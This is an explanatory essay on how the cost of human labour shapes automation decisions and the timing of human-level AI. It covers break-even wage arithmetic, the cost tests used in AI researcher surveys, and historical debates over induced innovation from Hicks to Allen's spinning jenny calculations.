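# How the cost of human labour affects automation and the arrival of human-level AI

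## Wages, machines and the decision to automate

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. Much of the gain to a business is the wages it saves, so where wages are low, firms have less reason to buy machines and inventors have less reason to create them. If this also holds for artificial intelligence (AI), the cost of human labour could affect how quickly AI spreads through the economy, and perhaps also the arrival of human-level AI, meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people do.

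Economists have debated since the 1930s whether wages affect automation. Wages might change how much existing machines are used, and they might also change when inventors develop new ones. These are separate questions and can have different answers.

### The break-even wage

The relevant cost for an employer is the labour cost, which is everything the employer pays for an hour of work, including wages, taxes and benefits. A worker who earns $22 an hour may cost the employer $30, including payroll taxes and health insurance.

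Suppose a firm can buy a $200,000 machine that lasts five years and costs $20,000 a year to power and repair, for a total of $60,000 a year. The machine does work that now takes staff 4,000 hours a year, roughly two full-time jobs. The break-even wage, the hourly labour cost above which the machine is cheaper than the workers it replaces, is $60,000 divided by 4,000 hours, or $15. If labour costs $30 an hour, the staff cost $120,000 a year and the machine saves the firm $60,000. If labour costs $5 an hour, the staff cost only $20,000 a year, and switching to the machine would cost the firm an extra $40,000.

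That comparison assumes that workers in both places produce the same amount per hour, which they often don't. Unit labour cost, the labour cost per unit of output, corrects for the difference. If one unit is the work that a $30 worker does in an hour, a $5 worker who takes twice as long costs $10 per unit. The firm then needs 8,000 hours of labour, which costs $40,000, so automating would lose it $20,000 rather than $40,000. Wage gaps between countries can therefore exaggerate the gap in what employers pay for the same work.

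The break-even wage also depends on how much work there is to replace. *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI* (Thompson and Saccocio, 2026) compares two bakeries that might use computer vision (software that interprets images) to check their ingredients for spoilage. The system costs about the same to build for each. A factory that bakes more than 70 million loaves a year can spread that cost over much more checking than a corner bakery, where the cost exceeds what the owner could save on wages. In the $60,000 example, a firm with only 1,000 hours of suitable work would break even at $60 an hour, while a firm with 40,000 hours would break even at $1.50 if one system could handle all of it.

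Someone also has to check the machine's output, and Thompson counts this work as part of the machine's cost. An unreliable system can therefore be a poor purchase even when its price is low. If staff in the example had to spend 1,000 hours a year reviewing output, the firm would save 3,000 hours of labour rather than 4,000, and the break-even wage would rise from $15 to $20.

Each firm either buys the machine or doesn't, but firms differ in their wages and amounts of work, so a rise in labour cost pushes only some of them past their break-even point. Economists describe the overall response with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a one per cent change in another. If the elasticity of machine purchases with respect to labour cost is 0.5, a 10 per cent rise in labour cost goes with about 5 per cent more purchases.

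### Adoption and invention

These calculations all concern adoption, a firm's decision to use a machine or program that already exists. The firm compares yearly costs and can later reverse the decision. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, cites the historian Mark Elvin's example of a sophisticated wheel used to spin hemp in 14th-century China. Later spinners abandoned the wheel and never adopted it for cotton, largely, in Elvin's view, because cheap and abundant labour made it unprofitable.

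Automation innovation is the invention of new technology that lets machines do tasks people did before. The inventor pays the research cost once, in advance, whether the machine then sells ten copies or ten thousand. The inventor weighs that cost against the combined savings of all future buyers, because no buyer will pay more for a machine than it saves.

If the $60,000 system had not been invented yet, its sales would also have to cover the cost of research. Suppose each copy costs $60,000 a year to build and run. A buyer whose labour costs $30 an hour would pay up to $120,000 a year, leaving the inventor at most $60,000 a year after those costs. If the research costs $50 million, ignoring interest, ten buyers over ten years would bring in at most $6 million, and the project would fail. A thousand buyers would bring in up to $600 million over the same period, or up to $200 million if their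 labour cost $20 an hour. A large market with moderate wages can therefore be worth far more to an inventor than a small one with high wages.

Acemoglu builds the distinction into his models. In one, firms choose their own technology. In the one he uses most, a monopolist develops technology and sells better machines to many firms. Following the economist Paul Romer, he treats technology separately because ideas are non-rival, meaning that one firm's use of an idea does not stop another from using it.

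High wages can also shrink the market for an invention, which weakens the incentive to invent. Acemoglu points out that when labour is scarce and expensive, fewer workers could use a new technology and the firms that might buy it are less profitable. In the example, a rise in labour cost from $20 to $30 triples the saving per buyer, so the inventor comes out ahead unless more than two-thirds of the buyers disappear. But some inventions are tools that make each worker more productive, and then fewer workers means fewer tools sold. In Acemoglu's analysis, whether scarce labour encourages or discourages invention depends on whether better technology lowers or raises the output added by one more worker.

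A firm's decision to adopt a machine depends on labour costs where it operates, whereas an inventor's decision to develop one depends on labour costs in every market the inventor can sell to. If wages fell in one small country, firms there might immediately delay buying machines, but inventors elsewhere would have almost as much reason to develop them. A country with cheap labour may eventually use machines whose development was paid for by customers in high-wage countries.

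General-purpose AI moves more of the fixed cost of automation from the adopter to the developer. Thompson notes that a firm can start using a general-purpose model, which providers sell by the token (a short piece of text), for far less than a custom vision system would cost. A corner bakery, for example, no longer has to pay for its own system. The developer still has to recover the cost of creating the model but can spread it over customers in many occupations and countries, so the wages of any one group of workers matter less to the decision to build it.

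### Many tasks, many break-even wages

Most jobs mix work that suits machines with work that does not. Economists represent this with task models, in which production consists of many tasks, each done by people or machines. A firm gives each task to whichever does it more cheaply. Acemoglu credits an important class of these models to David Champernowne (1963) and Joseph Zeira (1998).

A hypothetical office has four tasks. Existing software is cheaper than a worker for sorting incoming mail when labour costs more than $3 an hour, for checking invoices above $10 and for answering routine enquiries above $25. No program can yet negotiate with suppliers. At a wage of $5, the office would automate only the sorting. If the wage rose to $30, it would also automate the invoices and enquiries, using software that already exists. The higher wage would not make any program able to negotiate, but it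 would increase the reward for writing one that could.

Technical progress lowers the break-even wage, above which a machine is cheaper than a worker, for tasks that machines can already do. It also enables machines to do tasks that none could do before. Complete automation depends on automating the last remaining task, however cheap the machines for all the others have become.

### What counts as human-level AI

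How wages could affect the date of human-level AI depends partly on the definition, and some definitions are based only on capability. The questionnaire that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent to AI researchers in 2012 and 2013, reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), described a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), described as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, 22.3 per cent answered that such AI already exists. A machine could meet either definition while costing a thousand dollars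 an hour to run, so under definitions like these wages could affect the date only by changing how much money and effort go into research.

The longest-running series of surveys of AI researchers, begun by Katja Grace's research project in 2016, includes cost in its definition of "high-level machine intelligence". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the full wording from the 2023 round, in which the milestone arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), on the first round, has the same phrase. The cost test remains in the latest round, which collected answers in December 2024 and was published in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A Hungarian news report on it, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek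 lázadói félnek* (2026), describes machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

Under this wording, the date depends on wages by definition. Suppose a machine can do the last remaining task as well as people can, at $40 for the amount of work a person does in an hour. It passes a capability test today but passes the cost test only where people cost more than $40 for the same work. Elsewhere, the wait depends on how fast the machine gets cheaper. If its cost halves every year, it undercuts $30 labour after about five months and $5 labour after three years. If halving takes ten years, the waits are about four years and thirty years. The wording also doesn't specify whether the machine has to cost less than workers in rich countries or less than the cheapest workers anywhere who can do the task.

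Respondents also received the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", which dates from the 2016 round. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reproduces that round's wording. The instruction lets respondents ignore how wages affect when firms buy machines. They must still compare prices, because a machine counts once someone could build and run it for less than the workers cost. For single tasks, such as folding laundry, Grace and colleagues used a looser test, asking only whether one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. In their survey, wages are therefore part of the forecast for all tasks together but not of the forecasts for single tasks.

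Respondents may not pay close attention to such wording. The surveys also ask about "full automation of labour", the point at which someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than workers. This is nearly the same event, with the same cost test, yet the answers to the two questions are decades apart. The figures below come from Grace and colleagues for 2022 and 2023 and from Portfolio for 2024.

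| Survey round | Year with a 50% chance, every task | Year with a 50% chance, every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. It may be partly because only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents had also been asked to think about several specific jobs before the question about occupations, but not before the one about tasks. Some may also have read the occupations question as one about adoption, although it told them to leave that out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, makes the same mistake when it describes the occupation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

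People retelling a forecast can also omit the cost test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of a group of forecasters expected the milestone by 2030, using the "better and more cheaply" definition, seemingly with robotics included. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the same median for what appears to be the same group, but defines the milestone as AI better than humans at every cognitive task. The second definition omits both cost and physical work, so a reader could take 2030 as the date for a much easier achievement than the one the forecasters had in mind.

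How much the cost test delays the milestone depends on which tasks are automated last. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name an occupation that machines would be among the last to take over. Computer and mathematical jobs were named most often (91 answers), followed by science (77), healthcare practitioners (56) and management (49). The answers might well be different now. Most of these jobs pay well, at least in rich countries, so a machine that could do them could be expensive and still cost less than a worker. Capability is therefore probably the harder condition to meet. For low-paid physical work, cost may be the harder condition, since a robot can be able to do the job and still cost more than the person it would replace.

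## Early claims that costly labour leads to new machines, 1932 to 1973

The idea that wages affect what people invent, and not only what firms buy, goes back to the British economist John Hicks. In *Distribution and Economic Progress*, a chapter of his 1932 book *The Theory of Wages*, he concluded that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention", and leads inventors to economise on whatever has become relatively expensive. In Europe, capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) had grown faster than the labour force for several centuries, so the expensive input was labour. Hicks used this to explain why most inventions seemed to save labour rather than capital. He also considered whether people noticed labour-saving inventions more because they caused more social friction, or whether the sciences of the previous two centuries, chiefly mechanics and physics,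 favoured machinery. He doubted that either explanation was enough, since physics had also produced wireless, the standard example of an invention that saved capital.

Hicks described three ways an economy can respond when labour becomes more expensive. Consumers can switch to goods that take less labour to make. Firms can start using known methods that were previously unprofitable, which is called adoption. Inventors can search for new methods, which is called automation innovation when those methods use machines. All three reduce the amount of labour per unit of output, so a fall in that amount does not show that new methods have been invented.

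He called inventions that result from a change in relative prices "induced" and all others "autonomous". He expected nearly all induced inventions to save labour and assumed that autonomous ones had no bias either way, so that inventions as a whole would tend to save labour. This fits the pattern he set out to explain, but he did not count autonomous inventions to check his assumption. He also did not think that prices alone determined how much people invented, and wrote that both kinds of invention would be rare when science was stagnant.

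Some induced inventions would have been profitable even before wages rose. Suppose someone invents a machine in response to a wage rise from $10 to $20 an hour. If the machine's break-even wage is $15, the rise created the market for it, since nobody would have bought it at $10. If its break-even wage is $8, it would have been profitable all along, and the rise only prompted someone to look for it. Hicks thought inventions like the $8 machine were uncommon, but that they were the only induced inventions that could reduce workers' total real income. Such inventions are also harder to explain, because inventors already had a reason to look for them.

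### American land and American machines

The economist Erwin Rothbarth applied a similar idea to the United States in 1946, and the historian H. J. Habakkuk developed it in *American and British Technology in the Nineteenth Century* (1962). Europeans had been commenting on American technology for more than a century, and Temin noted in *Labor Scarcity and the Problem of American Industrial Efficiency in the 1850's* that their comments had hardly changed.

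Habakkuk argued that labour cost more in the United States than in Britain because American land was abundant. A labourer could move west and make a good living from a farm, so a factory owner in an eastern city had to offer at least as much to keep him. The supply of labour was also less elastic than in Britain, meaning that an owner who wanted to expand could not easily find more workers at the going wage. In a passage that Acemoglu quotes, Habakkuk wrote that this gave the American owner "a greater inducement than his British counterpart to replace labour by machines".

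Habakkuk claimed that higher wages led American owners to buy more labour-saving machines than British owners did, and that this demand gave American machine-makers a reason to design more of them. For example, if a machine that does one person's work costs $250 a year, an American owner who pays that person $300 a year would buy it, but a British owner who pays $200 would not.

*The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion* (Thirtle and Ruttan, 1986), a survey of research on technical change, describes several objections. Temin pointed out that neither Rothbarth nor Habakkuk clearly distinguished having more machinery per worker from having better machinery. The best machines might have been the same in America and Britain. If American industry grew faster, or its machines wore out sooner, its factories would have had newer equipment on average, regardless of how wages affected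 invention.

Abundant land also seems to have made capital expensive. In *Land Abundance, Interest-Profit Rates and Nineteenth Century American and British Technology*, Field (1983) concluded that virtually every sector of the American economy used less capital relative to other inputs than its British counterpart. He attributed this to higher American interest and profit rates, which he traced to the abundance of land. His related essay, *Land Abundance, Factor Returns, and Nineteenth Century American and British Technology*, argues that American technology was distinctive for saving capital, for example by using buildings and equipment with shorter service lives. Higher wages encourage mechanisation only if they are high relative to the cost of machines. In the example above, the American owner would keep his $300 worker if the machine cost $375 a year rather than $250.

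Others suggested that American machines saved labour by using up cheap natural resources, such as wood. The economic historian Robert Allen tested this with price data in *American Exceptionalism as a Problem in Global History* (2013). He had earlier argued that high wages and cheap energy drove Britain's Industrial Revolution, and had supposed that 19th-century America continued this pattern. He found that American wages were higher than British ones, but so was the cost of capital. Timber was about half the British price until around 1905, but most other materials cost more in the United States for much of the century, and iron was often two to three times as expensive.

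The timing of America's productivity lead also fits poorly with Habakkuk's argument. In the first decade of the 20th century, American manufacturing workers produced about twice as much as British ones. Historians dispute when this lead began, but Allen dates it to the late 19th century, long after American wages had become high. He attributes it to falling energy prices, mass schooling and the growth of manufacturing behind tariffs, which gave inventors a large market and firms more experience to learn from. He gives scarce labour some role, since schooling reduced the supply of child workers and so encouraged firms to make adults more productive.

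Rothbarth's original explanation had included the market as well as land. He thought American buyers accepted standardised goods more readily than British buyers did, so an American manufacturer could sell a single design in large numbers and spread the cost of specialised machinery over many units. This would favour machinery even if wages in the two countries were equal. The two explanations are hard to separate by comparing only Britain and America, because abundant land could have both raised wages and created a large class of customers with money to spend.

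### Elvin's account of China

The best-known case of cheap labour holding technology back is China, as the historian Mark Elvin described it in the early 1970s. The Chinese had a wheel for spinning hemp but never adopted it for cotton. Elvin also proposed a wider theory, the "high-level equilibrium trap", to explain why so few new machines followed.

*The High-level Equilibrium Trap*, an essay on the theory, reconstructs it step by step. Farmland and the available techniques are fixed. Farmers get better at combining seed, fertiliser, tools and labour, which raises output and allows the population to grow. But each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Eventually farmers are using their techniques as well as they can, and the population has grown until the harvest only just feeds it. Output is high for a pre-industrial economy, but nothing is left over to pay for research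 or new equipment. Labour is also so abundant that a machine that replaced workers would save very little.

Labour in a peasant household could cost even less than the market wage. An employer has no reason to hire someone who adds less to output than the wage. A family has to feed its members anyway, so it gains from having them spin cotton in the slack months even if they earn very little. A spinning machine would then save the family only hours that would otherwise go unused.

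The historian Kang Chao objected that a whole population could live at bare subsistence only if everyone had an equal share of the harvest, which no society could arrange. Victor Lippit estimated that landlords, moneylenders, merchants and the state held about 30 per cent of rural output, which was potentially available for investment. These objections weaken the claim that China could not afford new technology, but they don't affect the claim about cheap labour, because even a rich landlord gains little from a machine that replaces very cheap workers.

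Huang challenged the cheap-labour claim itself, arguing that some available innovations would have made each worker more productive without replacing anyone, and that cheap labour is no obstacle to such innovations. *The High-level Equilibrium Trap* also points out that Elvin's model assumes fixed techniques and so cannot explain why techniques stayed the same. A better seed or a cheaper pump could have appeared at any stage and raised the limit on output.

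Elvin himself gave reasons that had little to do with wages. He argued that cotton merchants bought yarn and cloth in an efficient market and never needed to supervise production, so they had capital but knew little about spinning. The spinners had neither the capital nor the education to improve it. He also thought the size of the Chinese market was an obstacle, because demand had to change much more to make a difference. Rothbarth treated a large market as an advantage. Both could be right, since a large market helps an inventor only if the customers can afford the machine, and a household that spins in its spare months probably can't. With so many causes working in the same direction, it is impossible to tell from the Chinese case how much cheap labour alone discouraged new machines.

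Elvin's account of transport shows how slow adoption might also slow invention. In the early 20th century, Chinese boats could carry most goods more cheaply than railways on comparable routes, so railways spread mainly where water transport was poor. Choosing the cheaper method makes sense at the time, but some technologies become cheaper only after years of use and improvement. If a new machine will cost more than the old method for its first five years, few firms can afford to wait. Cheap labour could likewise deprive a new machine of the early users whose experience would improve it.

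### Why save labour in particular?

The economist W. E. G. Salter challenged Hicks's reasoning in 1960. A competitive firm hires workers and buys machines until the last dollar spent on either adds the same amount of output. At that point, Salter argued, however high wages are, no input is expensive relative to what it produces. Thirtle and Ruttan quote his conclusion that "any advance that reduces total cost is welcome". An invention that saves $1,000 of machinery is worth as much to the firm as one that saves $1,000 of labour. Paul Samuelson raised the same objection in the 1960s.

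Acemoglu later stated the problem more formally. If competitive firms choose their own technology and have already chosen the most profitable one, a small change in technology cannot raise output net of the technology's cost. Scarce labour may change which technology they choose, but that change is not an advance. For scarce labour to cause an advance, some other condition must hold, such as inventors selling to many firms.

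Salter accepted that costly labour leads firms to use more machinery. But he counted every machine that engineers could design with existing scientific knowledge as an option the firm already had. If a mill owner paid for a new loom based on known principles, Salter would call that substitution, not technical change. Thirtle and Ruttan therefore consider his rejection of induced innovation a matter of definition. Someone still has to spend time and money designing the loom, so wages could affect when it appears, whatever economists call the work. But the difference in definition doesn't resolve Salter's point about the two $1,000 savings.

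William Fellner answered that firms consider future wages as well as today's. Suppose one design saves $1,000 of labour a year at today's wages and another saves $1,000 of machinery a year. If wages rise by 3 per cent a year while the price of machinery stays the same, the labour-saving design will save about $1,340 a year after ten years and $1,810 after twenty. A firm that expects this will prefer the labour-saving design, although both designs save the same amount today. In this argument the incentive comes from the expected growth of wages rather than their level, so it would exist in a poor country with fast-rising wages but not in a country with high but stagnant wages.

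Fellner also argued that when labour is scarce throughout the economy, a competitive firm may not be able to hire as many workers as it wants at the going wage. It then learns from experience to focus on inventions that save labour. Habakkuk made a similar point about the inelastic supply of American workers.

### Kennedy's frontier

Charles Kennedy proposed another answer in 1964. He assumed that firms face a menu of possible inventions, which he called the innovation possibility frontier. Inventions that save a larger percentage of the labour needed per unit of output save a smaller percentage of the capital. Firms choose the invention that reduces their total costs most.

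If labour makes up a share *s* of costs, and an invention cuts labour needs by *b* per cent and capital needs by *k* per cent, total costs fall by about *sb* + (1 − *s*)*k* per cent. The table shows how much three hypothetical inventions would cut total costs for firms with different labour shares.

| Invention | Cut in labour needs | Cut in capital needs | Fall in costs, labour share 30% | Fall in costs, labour share 60% | Fall in costs, labour share 80% |
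|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| B | 3% | 2% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| C | 1% | 3% | 2.4% | 1.8% | 1.4% |

A firm that spends 80 per cent of its costs on labour would choose A, one that spends 60 per cent would choose B, and one that spends 30 per cent would choose C. This is consistent with Salter, because each firm wants the largest fall in total cost. Firms choose labour-saving inventions when labour is a large share of their costs, because a given percentage cut in labour then saves more money.

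A higher wage can raise or lower labour's share of costs, however, depending on how easily firms can replace workers with existing machines. If wages rise by 10 per cent and firms can replace only a few workers, labour's share goes up and Kennedy's firms favour labour-saving inventions more strongly. If firms can easily switch to existing machines, they may cut employment so much that labour's share falls, which shifts their incentive away from labour-saving inventions and towards capital-saving ones.

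Kennedy wanted to explain why the shares of income going to labour and capital had stayed roughly constant. When machines are poor substitutes for workers, labour-saving progress reduces labour's share of costs. Firms then have less reason to save labour and more reason to save capital, until the shares stabilise.

Critics mainly objected that Kennedy did not explain where his menu of inventions came from, how firms knew what was on it, or why using up the easy labour-saving inventions did not make the next ones harder to find. Research also cost nothing in his model. William Nordhaus compared this to a world in which "a new book of blueprints falls from the sky every period". In Syed Ahmad's 1966 model, firms chose among the designs they could expect to develop with a fixed amount of skill and time, and relative input prices determined their choice. But like Kennedy, Ahmad assumed that the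 whole set of possible designs improved over time, whatever the wage.

### Direction and pace

In these models wages could influence which inventions firms chose, but they did not determine how fast invention as a whole progressed. *Technological Change and the Quest for Productivity Growth* (2022) contrasts the tradition that began with Hicks, in which changes in input prices affect both the pace and the direction of technical change, with Samuelson's, in which the relative abundance of inputs affects only the direction. If wages affect only direction, higher wages can make a labour-saving machine arrive sooner only by drawing effort away from other inventions.

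*A Microeconomic Approach to Induced Innovation* (Binswanger, 1974) tried to explain the pace and direction of technical change together by including the cost of research. In its model, research is a series of trials with diminishing returns, and a firm continues until the next trial would cost as much as it is likely to save. The value of a research project depends on the total cost of the labour and capital it would save over the life of the new equipment, not on the wage alone. Binswanger concluded that economists should abandon Kennedy's frontier because the conditions needed to keep it stable were too restrictive.

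He also found that higher wages could make new technology less labour-saving. Suppose a firm has two lines of research. One mainly saves labour, and the other mainly saves machinery but also saves some labour. A wage rise makes both more valuable. If the mainly labour-saving line has few good ideas left, most of the extra research may go into the other. The firm then does more research in total, but its new technology saves more machinery relative to labour than it would have without the wage rise.

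The increase in research depends on two of Binswanger's assumptions. The first is that the firm has no fixed research budget, so it can spend more without cutting another project. The second is that the firm's output is fixed, so the model leaves out any effect of higher wages in shrinking the market for an invention. Economists had no general rule for which effect would be larger until Acemoglu's 2010 theorem.

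Researchers could not settle the question with the available data either. If wages and the number of machines per worker rise together, firms may be buying more machines of a known type, inventors may be creating better ones, or both. Thirtle and Ruttan describe a literature on the impossibility of measuring the two effects at the same time. Hicks later acknowledged that he had left it "rather obscure" whether his induced inventions were new technology or substitution within existing technology. To tell the two effects apart, researchers needed cases where wages had changed for reasons unrelated to technology, with separate records of the machines firms bought and the machines people invented.

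## Were high wages the cause of Britain's Industrial Revolution? The debate since 2001

The Industrial Revolution, the mechanisation of British industry that began around 1760, is the most debated case of expensive labour leading to new machines. In 2001 Robert Allen published a comparison of wages and prices in European cities since the Middle Ages. He later used such data to argue that the revolution began in Britain because labour there was expensive and coal was cheap. In his account, machines that lost money elsewhere were profitable in Britain, which gave people there a reason to invent them.

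Allen (2010), in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, traced the high wages to overseas trade. London grew from about 50,000 people in 1500 to a million in 1800, largely because of its port, and employers had to compete for workers. If this is right, British wages rose for reasons unrelated to machines, as a test of induced innovation requires.

As in 19th-century America, the incentive to mechanise depended on wages relative to the cost of machines, and also of energy. Allen estimated that by the 18th century the ratio of wages to the cost of capital was up to two and a half times as high in England as in France. Energy was cheapest on the British coalfields. Coal cut fuel costs at English glassworks to a sixth of the French level, which allowed them to compete with the French works at Saint-Gobain. The director of Saint-Gobain thought they could never match his prices,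 because an English worker spent three times as much on food and drink as a French one.

### The return on a spinning jenny

Allen's most detailed example is the spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves invented in about 1764. A woman at a spinning wheel made one thread at a time. The jenny turned a row of spindles from a single wheel, and the standard jenny for home use soon had 24 spindles. A spinning wheel rarely cost more than a shilling (12 pence), while a 24-spindle jenny cost about 70 shillings.

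Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, calculated the return that a woman spinning at home would earn by buying one. The rate of return *r* is the interest rate at which the yearly savings are just worth the price of the machine, *J*:

*J* = Σ (*w*·Δ*L* − *m*) / (1 + *r*)^*t*, summed over the years *t* = 1 to 10

Here *w* is a spinner's daily wage, Δ*L* is the number of days of labour saved each year and *m* is the yearly cost of maintenance. The labour saved is

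Δ*L* = *Y* × *D* × (1 − 1/*P*)

where *Y* is the number of working days in a year, *D* is the share of a full day that the woman spends spinning and *P* is her output per hour on the jenny relative to the wheel. In his central case Allen used 250 days, 40 per cent and a threefold rise in output. The woman had been spinning for the equivalent of 100 full days a year, and the jenny saved her two-thirds of them.

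| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Spinner's daily wage | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Days of labour saved a year | 67 | 67 |
| Value of the labour saved | 417 pence | 600 sous |
| Yearly maintenance | 84 pence | 280 sous |
| Yearly saving after maintenance | 333 pence | 320 sous |
| Rate of return | 38% | 2.5% |

Other investments yielded about 15 per cent, so the jenny was a good purchase in England and a poor one in France. For India, Allen's central estimate was a loss of 5.2 per cent a year. This figure is much less certain, because he had no data on Indian jenny prices or women's wages. He estimated the price from an index of capital prices and assumed that women earned half as much as male labourers.

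Purchases followed the same pattern. Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies in 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, almost all in factories with state support. The French had known about the machine since at least 1771, when John Holker, an English exile who inspected manufacturing for the French government, sent his son to Lancashire for one. The government promoted copies, but women spinning at home did not buy them.

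Several of Allen's inputs are rough. He found prices only for larger workshop jennies and halved them. He took the maintenance rate from a hand-operated spinning machine used in India in the 1950s. He therefore repeated the calculation for nine combinations of hours and productivity. The English return ranged from 12 to 59 per cent. It was at least 15 per cent in eight of the nine cases, compared with one of the nine for France.

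### Which assumptions drive the result

The return on a jenny differed between the countries more because of the machine's price than because of wages. At about two sous to the penny, a French spinner earned 28 per cent less than an English one, while a French jenny cost two-thirds more. If French spinners had earned the English wage but paid the French price, the return would have been just under 15 per cent. With the French wage and the English price, it would have been about 22 per cent, and the jenny would have been worth buying. This is consistent with Allen's argument, which concerns the ratio of wages to machine prices. But jennies may have cost more in France because few people there could build them, in which case skills are part of the explanation.

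Allen also made an even more important assumption, that a woman who bought a jenny would spin the same amount of yarn as before and finish sooner. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, pointed out that she would then use her expensive machine for only 33 days a year. If she kept working for 100 days, she would produce as much as she had in 300 days at the wheel, so the jenny would save 200 days of labour rather than 67. With Allen's other numbers unchanged, the return rises to 138.8 per cent in England and 53.5 per cent in France. The French return is above 15 per cent in eight of the nine combinations. Gragnolati and colleagues concluded that relative prices could not explain why the jenny spread in England but not in France.

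In *The Spinning Jenny*, Allen (2011) defended his result by arguing that spinners probably aimed for a certain level of consumption and worked only enough to reach it. In *Spinning their Wheels*, Allen (2018) accepted that the critics' version was more realistic, but added the work of preparing cotton for spinning, which they had left out. The cotton has to be cleaned and its fibres combed straight (carding), and the jenny did not speed up this work. With it included, he again found that the jenny was profitable in England but not in France.

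A rough calculation shows why carding matters so much. Allen estimated that a pound of yarn took 2.07 days of work, including one day of spinning. If a jenny triples the speed of spinning, a pound still takes 1.4 days, so a woman who does every step herself produces only 48 per cent more yarn. At Allen's prices, and with 100 days of work a year, the jenny would then return about 22 per cent in England and lose money in France. If she could get cotton that someone else had already carded, she could spend all her time at the jenny, and it would pay in France too. The jenny therefore pays in England either way, but whether it pays in France depends on how households divided up the work.

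### From using machines to inventing them

This calculation concerns the jenny's adoption. To explain its invention, Allen argued that it needed no new science and little inspiration. Many people had thought of a spinning machine, and there are reports of some in Norwich early in the 18th century. The hard part was getting one to work reliably, which took Hargreaves about three years, with support from Robert Peel, a small-scale merchant. Allen estimated that this cost no more than £500. Nobody would have spent that much without expecting the machine to be useful, and it would not have been useful in France or India.

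He did not think high wages were enough. The Dutch Republic also had high wages, but it had no cotton industry, so a cotton-spinning machine would have had no buyers there. In Britain, cotton consumption was growing.

The argument has a gap, since a French inventor could have developed a jenny to sell in Britain. Hargreaves's rewards also fit the argument poorly. Mobs destroyed his machines, and his lawyer advised him that his patent would fail in court because he had already sold jennies. Allen answers that usefulness can motivate inventors who don't expect to get rich. His example is Samuel Crompton, who did not patent his spinning mule, which combined the jenny with the rollers of Richard Arkwright's water frame.

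To explain why nobody had invented the jenny earlier, Allen (2013), in *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution*, estimated the return an English spinner would have earned on one at different dates. The return was always below 3 per cent before 1700, but reached 20 per cent in 1700 and about 33 per cent by the mid-eighteenth century. He attributed the rise to the wool industry, whose demand for spinners increased 14-fold between 1500 and 1770. This raised women's pay, including in cotton, because spinners could switch between fibres.

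### How the machines reached low-wage countries

In Allen's account, technology develops in two stages. The first versions of the great inventions barely covered their costs even in Britain. Engineers and users then improved them in ways that reduced the use of every input, including those that were cheap in Britain. Eventually the machines became cheaper than hand labour even where wages were low, and other countries adopted them.

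Allen's clearest example is the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 used so much coal that it was practical mainly at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing. In 1727 a pumping engine burned 44 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour. By 1847 the best engines needed 3 pounds, and the price of coal hardly mattered. Cotton spinning followed a similar course, and by the mid-19th century many countries were using improved versions of the mule.

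The jenny did not need a large improvement. On Allen's original assumptions, a French jenny would have returned 15 per cent if it had cost about 28 per cent less. Low wages can thus delay the use of a machine without preventing it. The improvements came from people already using the machines, most of them in Britain.

### Did spinners earn high wages?

In 2018 the economic historians Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider published thousands of records of what hand spinners earned and produced. Most spinners earned very little, and many produced far less than the pound of yarn a day that Allen had assumed. If spinners were already cheap to employ, replacing them with machines would have saved little money.

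Allen replied that the records did not give hours of work. He had assumed that a woman spinning full time earned 8 pence a day, but that the typical spinner worked 40 per cent of full time and so earned 3.2 pence. The lower figure is close to the average Humphries and Schneider found for the years after 1730, when the records become plentiful. He also objected that many of their productivity figures came from spinning schools and poor relief, whose workers were either learning to spin or unable to support themselves.

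Allen added two pieces of evidence on cotton. Richard Guest's 1823 history of the industry put the cost of spinning a pound of coarse cotton in 1760 at 9 pence. Allen divided this by the 8.275 pence a day that women servants earned, and concluded that the work took 1.09 days. An American government study of 1899, based on interviews with retired workers about old hand methods, implied 1.15 days. The first figure cannot show that spinners were well paid, because Allen obtained it by assuming that they earned as much as servants. The second does not depend on that assumption, and together with Guest's price it implies that a full-time spinner earned about 7.8 pence a day, close to Allen's original figure.

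Humphries and Schneider responded in 2020 in *Losing the Thread* with more than 1,500 further observations, which again showed low pay. They noted that Guest's numbers came from an unsourced footnote written some sixty years after the event. They also doubted that poor women would choose to leave their wheels idle. They argued that many spinners worked full days whenever they could get fibre and had no spinning work at other times, so many of the recorded earnings were for full days. Allen had relied on a contemporary's claim that married women spun less than half as much as single women. Humphries and Schneider found a difference of no more than 10 per cent in archival records.

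They also argued that hours were secondary, because merchants paid spinners by the pound and so cared about unit labour cost, however long the spinner took. Low daily earnings therefore do not refute Allen on their own. But Humphries and Schneider also examined the rates paid per pound, and found that neither these rates nor daily wages changed in a way that could explain the invention and spread of the jenny.

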